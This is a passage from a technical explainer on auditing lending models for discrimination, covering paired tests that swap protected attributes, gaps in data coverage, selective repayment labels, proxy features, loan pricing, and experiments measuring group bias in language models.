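Simple linear models did well in these simulations, but the true relationship was linear. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to Boston house values. It explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. The average house value was 22.5, and the model predicted 6.0 for a house valued at 8.8. When a widely used explanation method fed the model altered versions of that house, some of the predictions fell to about −1,000.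 A random forest trained on the same houses was much less affected, so how badly a model extrapolates depends on both the method and the data.

Hooker and Mentch treat the apparent influence of x₂ as a mistake because they want to know which features matter in the world. In a paired test, the same influence is a correct finding, since the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners. Their remedies therefore do not carry over easily to paired tests. One is to retrain the model without the feature and measure how much accuracy falls. This shows how useful the feature is, but not how the lender's current model treats a given file. Borgonovo and colleagues instead restrict the changes to values that are realistic given the other features. Where the data contain only one group, no other value of A is realistic by that standard, which rules out the paired comparison.

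### How coverage thins as features are added

With one feature besides A, anyone can spot the gap in the table. Now suppose there are 7,000 protected applicants and the auditor sorts each feature into five bands:

| Features | Cells | Average per cell | Cells expected to be empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 11.2 | Almost none |
| 5 | 3,125 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.45 | 64% |

The last column assumes that each applicant is equally likely to fall into any cell. Real applicants cluster, so more cells are empty, but the emptiest ones affect fewer people. Protected attributes also multiply the cells. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that the number of intersections grows exponentially while the sample in each one shrinks. Looking at men and women separately would halve every average in the table.

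Enough extra data would fill most of these cells. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe a problem that remains even with unlimited data. They study strict overlap, a stronger version of positivity that many modern estimation methods rely on:

η ≤ P(A = a | X = x) ≤ 1 − η

The number η is a fixed minimum, such as 10%, that applies at every x. Small differences between groups add up when there are many features. If men and women differ slightly in each of several hundred unrelated features, a program can often guess an applicant's sex with near certainty from all of them together, which means hardly anyone of the other sex has a similar file.

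Strict overlap rules this out, which means that the differences must be small. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the features are uncorrelated within each group and measured in standard deviations. For p features, the average difference between the groups' means can then be at most:

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

With η at 10%, the numerator is 2.67, so features could differ on average by at most 1.33 standard deviations if there are four of them, 0.27 if there are 100, and 0.027 if there are 10,000.

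The limit is looser for features that are strongly correlated, as income, loan size and property value usually are. Instead of the formula, a lender can use another result from D'Amour and colleagues, which connects overlap to how accurately a program can guess group membership. The share of applicants for whom each group has a probability of at least η cannot exceed (1 − accuracy)/η. If a program correctly guesses the sex of 95% of new applicants, at most half of applicants have files for which each sex has at least a 10% chance. At 99% accuracy, the limit is one in ten.

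Where the two groups don't overlap, an analyst can assume that the effect of group membership is the same everywhere, estimate it where both groups appear, and apply it to everyone else. The logistic regression relied on this assumption when it applied the factor of 1.714 from middle incomes to high ones, and the records cannot confirm that the factor holds there.

### Finding the gaps

An auditor who can only query the model can count flips but cannot tell which flips the training data support. Every check on coverage requires the training data, or at least a summary of how many people from each group the data include and what those people's finances are.

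The simplest check is to count the members of each group in each cell. The result depends on the width of the bands, because wide bands can hide a gap and narrow ones can create hundreds. The check also needs a minimum count. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) mentions a rule of thumb of about 30 records, and survey guidance of 20 to 50 for a minor subgroup.

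A full list of groups with too few records can be long and hard to use, so Asudeh and colleagues look for only the broadest ones. They call a combination such as "widowed and Hispanic", with age and sex left open, a pattern. If a pattern has too few records, so does every narrower pattern within it, so the narrower ones don't need to be listed. They applied this method to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people whom US courts had assessed for their risk of reoffending. Using sex, age, race and marital status, and requiring at least 10 records per pattern, they found 65 of these broadest uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two characteristics. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended more than once.

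Someone still has to read the list and discard impossible combinations. The search can also become very slow, because the number of uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of features. The search works best on the few features that matter most to the lender's decisions.

With more features, an auditor can fit a model that predicts group membership from X and plot the predicted probabilities for each group. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives a reassuring example from a study of quitting smoking. The curves for quitters and non-quitters lie almost on top of each other, with probabilities between 0.044 and 0.759. According to the guide, such a plot describes only the sample and the fitted model, so it cannot establish whether positivity holds in the population. The plot also does not show which kinds of applicant are missing.

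When the attribute is age, very few people may have exactly the reference value. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026), which deals with financial decisions, estimates the probability that a value falls within an interval. An auditor who sets a₀ to 40 could use this to estimate how likely someone with a given file is to be between 35 and 45.

An auditor can check coverage separately for each changed file by measuring its distance to the closest training record that has the new value of A. To do this, the auditor must decide how many dollars of income count as much as one missed payment, and different choices can produce different nearest neighbors. With dozens of features, almost every record is far from every other.

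A related check is whether the file lies between real examples or beyond them. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a version that uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the members of a group. A file outside the hull requires extrapolation. This test is also hard to pass with many features, and it can miss a gap in the middle of the data. If a group's members had only low or high incomes, a middle income would still be inside the hull.

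As the example of the three models suggests, the auditor or lender can check more directly whether the data determine the difference in scores within a pair by training several models that fit the data about equally well and comparing their outputs for that pair. If the difference is 0 points in one model, 25 in another and 3.3 in a third, the data do not determine it. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because models of the same type may fill in missing data in the same way.

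### What to do about a gap

Adding records from a missing group can help, as Asudeh and colleagues showed with the COMPAS data. They trained a decision tree to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. With no Hispanic women in the training data, it was right about them less than half the time. Accuracy for the group rose as they added the records of up to 80 other Hispanic women, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so a lender tracking only that figure would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

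Each of the 20 women accounts for 5 percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain. The low accuracy alone would not have shown that missing data was to blame. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups when their features or outcomes have different distributions. The improvement after adding records is better evidence that coverage was the cause.

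The loss of accuracy from leaving a group out of the training data varies. When Asudeh and colleagues removed women of "other races", accuracy for them was 39%. For men of "other races" it was 59%, which Asudeh and colleagues attribute to these men more closely resembling the people who remained. A model's default can be roughly right if the missing group behaves like the others, but checking this requires data on some members of the group.

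One new record can fill several gaps, so planning the collection can reduce the number of records needed. For the COMPAS data, the algorithm identified five kinds of people, such as widowed Hispanics between 20 and 40, who together would cover every realistic pair of characteristics. A lender has less freedom than a researcher because it cannot choose who applies. It could pool records with other lenders or advertise to groups that rarely apply, but neither will fill a structural gap.

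Restricting the claim to regions with enough of both groups is simple, but it can exclude most applicants if group membership is easy to predict, as the limit from D'Amour and colleagues implies. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) favors overlap weights, which reduce the influence of people in one-sided regions instead of applying a sharp cutoff. The resulting average describes a reweighted population that may not resemble the lender's actual applicants.

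Switching to another statistical method is unlikely to avoid the choice. In the simulations in *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026), almost every method performed poorly when overlap was low, even with correctly specified models. When the question concerns the process behind the records, an auditor can report a range for the effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates such ranges for the effects of race, age and sex on COMPAS scores.

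Dropping a region makes less sense when the question is about the model. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 protected applicants. The decision flips for 27 of the 900 in well-covered regions, or 3%, and for 20 of the 100 in poorly covered regions, or 20%. The overall rate of 4.7% doesn't show this difference, but reporting only the 3% would leave out 20 people whose decisions depend on A. The tester ran the model on all 100 files from the poorly covered regions, so they were tested, but the test doesn't show whether the model's different treatment of the two groups there has any basis in the data. A good report would give both flip rates and the number of training examples behind each.

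The 20 flips also need a different fix. In a well-covered region, a flip may come from a real difference in past decisions or repayment, and the lender has to ask whether it may use that difference. The data contain no such difference for the lender to justify using in an empty region, and the lender could choose a model with a more cautious default.

### Missing repayment outcomes

Counting applications can overstate coverage for a model that predicts default, because refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender. A region with 40 protected applicants meets the rule of thumb, but if the lender approved only two of them, the model has only two of their repayment records to learn from.

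The lender's own model partly determines which applicants have repayment outcomes on record. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which the lender publishes a model, scores applicants, observes repayment only for those whose scores reach the cutoff, and trains the next version on those borrowers. If an early version wrongly scores protected applicants in some region below the cutoff, the lender refuses them all and never collects the repayment data that would correct the error.

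Past discrimination can also make a model appear to favor the group that suffered it. Suppose that, in both the protected and reference groups, half the applicants with certain recorded finances are reliable and default 5% of the time, while the other half default 25% of the time. Each group then has a true default rate of 15%. Loan officers can tell the two types apart in an interview, but the file does not record the difference. The officers approve every reference applicant but only the reliable protected applicants.

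The default rate in the loan records is then 15% for the reference group and 5% for the protected group. With a 10% cutoff, a model trained on these records will approve protected applicants and refuse reference applicants with the same finances. In a paired test, changing a protected applicant's entry to a₀ turns an approval into a refusal. The test correctly shows that the model favors protected applicants, but the model does so because the officers held those applicants to a stricter standard.

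Pfohl and colleagues explain when this kind of selection is harmless. If approval depended only on the recorded features and the group, the best predictor for approved applicants would also be the best for the rest. In the example, approval also depended on what the officers learned in the interview, which predicts default. Even without that problem, a model can learn about rejected applicants only if others with similar features in the same group were approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives single values for a model's accuracy and fairness only when both conditions hold, and otherwise gives ranges. A lender with a strict cutoff approves no one below it, so the second condition fails for those applicants.

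One common response is to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a fairness measure based only on accepted applicants misses any disparity among those rejected, and considers predicting the rejected applicants' outcomes with a second model. But if that model is trained only on approved loans, it has to extrapolate in the same places as the first. Approval rates and flip rates avoid this problem because neither requires repayment records.

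A more ambitious statistical correction uses a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts repayment but had no influence on approval once repayment and the other features are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Any lender that wants to predict default will use every feature that helps, so a feature that predicts repayment probably also influenced approval. Bücker suggests looking for a shadow variable outside the characteristics that the lender scores.

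Without such a feature, an analyst can state how different the refused applicants might be and calculate what follows. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits the difference with a number Γ. Among people with the same recorded features, the odds of default for refused applicants must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for approved ones. If a share p of approved applicants default, the rate for refused applicants is between:

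p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

Suppose 10% of approved borrowers in each group default and Γ is 2. The default rate among refused applicants could then be between 5.3% and 18.2%. If the lender refused half of the protected applicants, the default rate for the whole protected group is between 7.6% and 14.1%. If it refused a tenth of the reference applicants, the rate for the whole reference group is between 9.5% and 10.8%. The protected group's range is wider because the lender refused a larger share of its applicants. Its true rate could be up to 3.2 percentage points lower than the reference group's or up to 4.6 points higher, even though the recorded rates are equal. The data do not determine Γ, so the analyst has to justify it from other knowledge and should show the results for several values.

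Mansouri also works out which missing outcomes to recover first, giving priority to those that are most uncertain, would change the measured error most, and are cheapest to obtain. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% when outcomes were chosen at random.

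Those repayments existed before the experiment hid them. For a refused applicant, the nearest equivalent is often a similar loan from another lender, which may have had different terms. The lender can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This produces real outcomes below the cutoff, but also some extra defaults. If the lender samples each group separately, it can ensure that the smaller group does not end up with only two borrowers again.

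## What a test with no changed decisions can miss

Many US lenders leave race and sex out of their credit models. A paired test of such a model finds no changed decisions, whatever the model has learned from past loans, as with Verma and Rubin's model without gender. Often the applicant's file has no race or sex entry to change, because US law bars lenders from collecting protected characteristics from applicants for anything other than a mortgage. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online lender using estimates of race and sex that the lender had inferred from borrowers' names and addresses.

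The test still confirms that the program ignores the field, which is useful because a field can be excluded on paper but still used. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that converts every salary into an internal currency and replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 for a man or 87,321 for a woman. The model has no field for sex, yet it can base its decisions entirely on sex. A tester can find the changed decisions by changing the applicant's sex in the original application and letting the bank's software convert it, but will find none by working with the converted figures and leaving that digit alone.

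A model that uses the protected attribute can still pass the test if no applicant in the sample was close enough to the cutoff for changing the attribute to change the decision, or if the sample left out the kinds of applicants for whom the attribute matters.

### The dispute over inputs

Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that regulators should stop judging credit algorithms by their inputs. If a lender excludes race, any two people who are otherwise identical get the same predicted default probability, which is the condition a paired test checks. But other data about a person contain information about race, and an algorithm that searches for correlations can recover it. Gillis points out that this is most likely when the exclusion matters most, which is when race helps to predict default, for example because it correlates with family wealth that the lender cannot observe. Features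 that reveal race then help to predict default too.

Excluding A can also widen the gap between groups. In Gillis's example, FICO credit scores may reflect mortgage payments but not on-time rent payments, which are more common among minority applicants. Suppose that, at a certain score, protected applicants default 8% of the time and reference applicants 12%, because the score ignores the protected applicants' good record as tenants. If the two groups are equally large, a model without A predicts a 10% default rate for everyone with that score and, with a cutoff of 9%, refuses them all. A model with A would approve the protected applicants, and a paired test would record a flip for each of them.

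Gillis also rejects two stricter versions of the input rule. Excluding proxies as well would require a workable definition of a proxy, which nobody has. Allowing only approved features would make predictions less accurate and might entrench existing disadvantage. She would rather have regulators test the algorithm's output by comparing the prices that similar borrowers pay and checking whether a new algorithm widens or narrows the existing gaps.

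Defenders of input rules can answer that excluding the attribute satisfies a rule on treatment. In their view, a formula that gives the same weight to the same facts treats everyone alike, and any gap between groups falls under the rules on impact. Gillis herself describes exclusion as the mainstream reading of disparate treatment for algorithms. *Big Data and Discrimination* traces the focus on inputs to the view that discrimination law is mainly about formal or intentional discrimination.

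*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* defends a more demanding check on inputs. As Hurlin and colleagues describe it, the check relates each feature to the outcome the lender wants to predict, and drops the feature if the part that the outcome doesn't explain correlates with the protected attribute. The paper also argues that judging a model by its accuracy alone is contrary to long-standing US law.

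The paired test correctly shows that the model ignores the field. Gillis's argument undermines only the inference from this that the lender does not discriminate. The reply assumes that the lender, unlike the bank with the altered salaries, did not choose its features to separate the groups.

### How other features carry the attribute

A model can refuse mostly women without being told anyone's sex. For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 female and 1,000 male borrowers with the same finances. The women default 13% of the time and the men 10%. The lender also knows which borrowers shop at a certain store: 800 of the women and 200 of the men. Shopping there does not affect repayment.

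A model that uses sex predicts a default rate of 13% for women and 10% for men, so a lender with a 12% cutoff refuses every woman and no men. If the lender removes sex, the model's predictions depend only on whether an applicant is a shopper. Shoppers default 12.4% of the time, because most of them are women, and everyone else defaults 10.6% of the time. The lender now refuses all shoppers, who include 80% of the women and 20% of the men, but a paired test on sex finds no changed decisions because the model no longer uses sex.

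Several weak proxies together can be almost as good as the attribute itself. If the lender had three such features, unrelated to each other within each sex, an applicant with all three would have a 98.5% probability of being a woman. Flexible models can also pick up combinations that a simple formula would miss. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, women and men own pets equally often, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. Pet ownership alone gives no information about sex, but pet ownership and salary together do.

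A total-effect calculation, which changes an applicant's protected attribute and recomputes everything that depends on it, can miss discrimination through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues define proxies as effects of the protected attribute, so the calculation would change them too. But Chockler and Halpern give the example of parents' religion, which is an excellent proxy for an applicant's own religion but is a cause of it. If an analyst changes the applicant's religion, the parents' religion stays the same, and so does any decision based on it.

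Their other example is a bank that learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's software treats the two as separate inputs, so changing the entry for religion does not change the holidays. An analyst could add the missing arrow from religion to holidays, but only after noticing the connection, and the system's designers might not know that the model uses holidays at all.

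Chockler and Halpern therefore propose a check that needs no causal graph. The regulator first lists the allowed features, such as salary, which play the same role as the resolving features of Kilbertus and colleagues. Write v for their values and w for the values of other features. The lender passes if, for every combination with enough applicants,

|P(A = a | v, w) − P(A = a | v)| / sd(A) < ε

where sd(A) is the standard deviation of A and ε is a tolerance the regulator sets. In other words, the other features should reveal almost nothing about group membership beyond what the allowed ones reveal. In the store example, with no allowed features, half of all applicants are women but 80% of the shoppers are, so the value is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, far above any reasonable tolerance.

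The check depends on data coverage. Chockler and Halpern also worry that a bank with better software might find a pattern that the regulator's software doesn't detect. Because the check examines the applicants' data, a lender can fail it over a feature that has no weight in its model.

### Approval gaps in models that exclude the attribute

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured how large approval gaps can be when models are trained without sensitive attributes. The data were 20,000 anonymized applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. Alcarva trained several models and calculated the disparate-impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. The protected group was a disadvantaged subgroup defined by both ethnicity and socioeconomic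 position.

The protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's was 0.67 for a regularized logistic regression (one that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise) and 0.58 for a neural network. If a lender approved 80% of the reference group, it would approve about 54% of the protected group with the logistic regression and about 46% with the neural network. A paired test that changed only the attributes excluded from the models would find no changed decisions in either one.

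The neural network was also more accurate than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.734. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The wider gap might mean that the network found more proxies for ethnicity or that it made better use of ordinary financial information on which the groups differ, and the ratio does not show which. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) points out that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, which depends on a judgment about norms and context. Some difference in approval rates is unsurprising when a group is defined partly by socioeconomic position.

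Among applicants who were good risks, the logistic regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the protected group. This difference is harder to explain by ability to repay than the first figure. Alcarva also found that the gap could be reduced with little loss of predictive performance. Reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points (on a scale of 0 to 100).

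### Changing the proxies as well

A tester can extend the paired test by changing the suspected proxies along with the attribute, or instead of it if the attribute is not an input to the model. Choosing the new proxy values is difficult. The tester can give every applicant the same value, usually one typical of the group assumed to be treated best, or draw a value at random from the other group. The tester can also calculate the value that each applicant would have had in the other group, but this requires a causal model.

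In the store example, suppose the tester draws each woman's shopping habit from the men's records. Of the 800 women who shop at the store, about 640 become non-shoppers and gain approval. Of the 200 who do not, about 40 become shoppers and lose approval. Women's approval rate rises from 20% to 80%, the same as men's, so the extended test detects the whole gap that the original test missed.

The result depends on which features the tester changes, as another of Chockler and Halpern's examples shows. A program approves large loans for anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. In their invented population, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and men have high values of both, so everyone gets a loan. If the tester changes a woman's sex and both features, she still gets the loan and the program passes. If the regulator has allowed decisions to depend on salary, the tester holds it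 fixed and changes only sex and impulsivity. She is then refused, so the program fails.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a test of this kind. The test divides features into merit features and protected proxies, sets the proxies to a privileged baseline, and subtracts the new score from the original one. Barach applied it to a logistic regression that used census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as a job applicant advancing.

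The "proxies" in this experiment were the entries for sex, race and being over 40, which are themselves protected attributes. Barach therefore ran an ordinary paired test that changed three attributes at once, on a model that used all three. Of 14,653 decisions, 8% flipped, with 0.9% becoming favorable and 7.1% becoming unfavorable. Switching to a baseline that was privileged in every respect should rarely make a favorable decision unfavorable, so at least one of the three values was probably the wrong choice, most likely the one for age, since people over 40 tend to earn more.

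Barach then replaced every decision that flipped with its flipped outcome. The ratio of women's to men's advancement rates rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still well short of equality. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features, such as education and working hours, that correlate with the protected attributes. The figures also imply that the share of people who advanced fell from 12.8% to about 6.6%, which means that much of the improvement came from withdrawing favorable decisions.

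The method needs only a score, a cutoff and permission to rerun the model, and Barach expects it to work in lending. Reviewing the 5% of files with the largest changes in score found 55% of the people who had lost a favorable decision because of their protected attributes, compared with 6% for a random review. This result should carry over to lenders whose models use a protected attribute. The experiment offers little guidance for models that exclude the attribute, because it never changed a real proxy such as a postcode. Barach also acknowledges that the method misses any proxy that the tester fails to list.

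### How much weight does a proxy deserve?

If a decision changes when the tester changes a postcode, the postcode may still carry real information about repayment. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, propose comparing a model's reliance on such fields with the reliance the evidence supports. They tested the idea by having four language models choose which of two simulated patients should have priority.

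Each patient had a handful of numeric fields. Some always carried information about the patient's risk. Others, the proxies, differed between two hidden groups, and Wu and Xiao controlled how much these proxies added to the prediction of risk. They switched one patient's proxies to the values the patient would have had in the other group, held everything else fixed, and measured how much the probability of choosing that patient changed. For comparison, they fitted a linear regression to the same 80 example patients that the language model saw and made the same switch.

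When the proxies carried no information, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The language models still relied on them, to a degree that depended on the format. The table gives the change in percentage points with twelve fields when the proxies were written as plain numbers, as ordered levels from 1 to 4, and as arbitrary two-letter codes for the same four categories.

| Model | Numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
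|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

All four models relied more on ordered levels than on codes, although for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models may have treated a higher level as a sign of greater need, even though nothing in the examples supported this.

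Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly informative. The regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points, while the language models' barely changed. DeepSeek's was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 when they were informative enough to justify 23. An audit that recorded only the size of the change would not have shown that the first result was almost entirely unjustified and the second about right.

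Another test of the method used real hospital records, with the patient's insurer and source of admission as proxies for race. Replacing those values with ones drawn at random from the other group changed Claude Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. In a separate test, where being on Medicaid did predict risk, changing the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid moved its choices by 40.3 points, although the prediction rule justified only 10.4. The two tests differed in several ways, so the second does not explain the first. A lender that swaps proxies at random should also test specific changes, because a random draw can leave the values as they were. In the first test, only 379 of 1,200 patients ended up with different values.

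The comparison with a reference would be useful in credit. Wu and Xiao suggest starting with ordered fields that track group membership, such as income bands and credit tiers. A lender that uses a language model could replace its credit tiers with arbitrary codes and see whether the model relies less on that field.

The sizes of the errors do not apply to conventional credit models. Lenders fit those models to repayment records, much as Wu and Xiao fitted their regression, which correctly ignored the useless proxies. The reference is also harder to construct for loans. Wu and Xiao knew what every field was worth in their simulation, but a lender observes repayment only on the loans it grants. In the store example, shopping habits predict default through their association with sex. A statistical reference would therefore support giving those habits weight, but it would not settle whether the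 lender should do so.

### Errors that fall on one group

A model that uses no proxies for group membership can still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose most applicants of one national origin arrived recently, and the lender cannot read their credit records from abroad. In this group, as in the rest of the population, half the applicants have a 4% chance of defaulting and half have a 20% chance. The model can distinguish the two types among established residents, so with a 10% cutoff it approves the low-risk applicants and refuses the high-risk ones. For the recent arrivals, it can only predict the average of 12%, so it refuses them all.

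Of every 100 applicants in either group, 88 would repay. The lender approves 48 of those 88 established residents and none of the 88 recent arrivals. Changing the entry for national origin would not change any decision, because the missing credit records cause the refusals.

The relevant test compares approval rates among people who would repay, which is how Alcarva obtained the 16.5-point gap. But it requires knowing who would repay. The lender in this example has refused every recent arrival, so it has no repayment data on them, and the test fails where the problem is worst.

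Hurlin and colleagues offer formal tests for several such gaps, including differences in approval rates among applicants in the same risk class. In a database of retail borrowers, most models passed once they excluded gender, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. The settings that control how a model learns also strongly affected the result. To find the features responsible, the researchers looked for those that could remove the gap if every applicant had the same value, and sometimes one feature was enough. Some of these features correlated only weakly with gender and default, so a search for obvious proxies could have missed them.

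Huang and Hooker (2026) explain in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness. If the estimated gap in approval rates is 1 percentage point, with an interval from −4 to 6, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, although the true gap could be 6 points. They recommend setting a tolerance first, say 3 points either way, and passing the lender only if the whole interval lies inside it. The interval in this example extends beyond that tolerance, so the verdict would be "insufficient information".

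A model's estimates can also be too high or too low for a whole group. Coots and colleagues looked for this in 79,251 personal loans from 2019. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same features, without race or sex. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The lender's model probably made similar errors, because at any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men and Black borrowers more often than white ones.

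Adding estimated race and sex to the model corrected both errors. Approval rates would then rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers. Excluding race and sex therefore lowered approvals for women, which fits Gillis's point that exclusion can hurt a protected group, but raised them for Black borrowers. The corrected model would also fail a paired test, and Coots and colleagues note that US law would not permit it.

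The comparison of predicted and actual defaults covers only funded loans, but it is still much better than comparing default rates alone. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. If the approved applicants in one group have risks of 2% and 4%, and those in another have risks of 6% and 8%, the second group will default more than twice as often, although the lender applied the same standard to both.

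### Equal approval on unequal terms

A test that records only approvals misses differences in loan terms. On a three-year loan of $10,000, a woman who pays 11% interest instead of 9% pays about $338 more in total. If the pricing model uses sex as an input, the tester can check for such differences by recording the amount, duration and interest rate from both runs as well as the decision. A pricing model that excludes sex will give the same terms in both runs, so the tester needs another way to judge its prices.

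Coots and colleagues compare the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, these loans should earn similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

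A willingness to accept lower returns from safer borrowers would not explain the pattern, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the lender aimed for higher returns from them. Differences in shopping around are also an unlikely explanation, because Coots and colleagues found similar gaps when they estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer. The method's main weakness is that it ignores refusals. If a lender turned away minority applicants at random and gave fair terms to the rest, the returns would look normal.

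Another approach is to compare prices directly while controlling for risk. Huang and Hooker did this with quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. At every insurer, quotes were higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. They also tested for proxies by running each regression with and without the protected attribute to see whether the weight on another feature changed. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that change flagged no insurers, because it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty. With the correct formula, the change was statistically significant at all 34 insurers and large enough to flag at 16.

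Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration, because they had data on zip codes instead of individual customers. The proxy test also has a limit similar to the paired test's. If the regression included everything the pricing algorithm uses, in the right form, adding the protected attribute would change nothing.

In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study loan terms as decisions in their own right. They trained a causal model on past loans and used it to estimate the terms each woman would have received as a man. In New York mortgage records from 2017, they estimated that the typical woman would have received a loan about $29,500 larger as a man, counting the total effect. The direct effect, which corresponds to a paired test with the loan amount as the output, was about $6,700.

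The two effects can also have opposite signs. In data from the lender Home Credit, treating women as men in every respect raised both the loan amount and the regular payment. Changing sex alone raised the payment but slightly lowered the amount. Majumdar and colleagues describe this direct effect as worse terms for women, but their figures indicate worse terms for men, who would pay more for a smaller loan.

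Their method assumes positivity and assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the loan terms and the features or outcomes they study. It also treats the loan amount as the lender's choice, but borrowers usually ask for a particular amount. If women asked for smaller loans than men with the same finances, the method would attribute the difference to the lender.

### Repayment records that the lender has shaped

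Tests based on errors or profits rely on records of who repaid, and those records may reflect unequal treatment. Suppose 15% of borrowers in each group miss a payment. Staff call the reference borrowers, and two-thirds of those who missed a payment then catch up. They don't call the protected borrowers. The lender records default rates of 5% in the reference group and 15% in the protected group, and a model without A learns the difference through proxies.

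A paired test on A shows no changed decisions. Comparing predicted and recorded defaults reveals no problem either, because the predictions can match the records perfectly. If the auditor counted only payments missed before the lender called any borrowers, the rate would be the same in both groups. But early missed payments are a poor measure of the lender's eventual losses, so this test might also hide a real difference in risk. The lender could measure the effect of the calls directly by calling a random selection of late borrowers from both groups.

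Loan terms can affect repayment in the same way. In German Credit, Majumdar and colleagues estimate that 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid if they had received the terms given to women, which typically meant smaller and shorter loans, while only 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. Removing the loan terms from the model's inputs would not solve this, because the terms have already affected who is recorded as a defaulter.

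Majumdar and colleagues instead estimate each applicant's risk under a common set of terms. In German Credit, this lowered the men's estimated risk. The estimates depend on the same assumptions as before, and nobody observed how these men would have repaid on different terms. A lender controls the terms, so it could test the estimates by offering the adjusted terms to a small group of new borrowers and comparing their repayments with the prediction.

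## What a changed decision shows, with evidence from language models

Suppose a tester changes the sex entry in a woman's application and the model's refusal becomes an approval. If the model has no random element, this one change proves that its decision on this file depends on the sex entry, which refutes any claim that the lender's decisions never depend on sex.

One decision that changes with the applicant's sex does not show how the model treats women overall. The tester may have searched 100,000 files to find this one, and other women's files may flip the other way, so the model may favor women overall. The change also does not show whether the model is responding to a real difference in how often men and women with these finances repay. And if a computer generated the file, it may not resemble that of anyone who has ever applied for a loan.

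Experiments with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show how much work it takes to fill these gaps. A language model reads an application as text and can return a decision, a score or an interest rate. Lenders do not normally use one as the credit model itself, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that language models typically predict worse than established models when the data are tables of figures. But firms have begun using them as agents that assist mortgage officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

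### Real mortgage files with the race changed

The best-known experiment is dated, because it used models from 2024 and earlier. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each one and at what interest rate. The prompt gave the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state, and stated the applicant's race. They submitted each application six times, once for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790).

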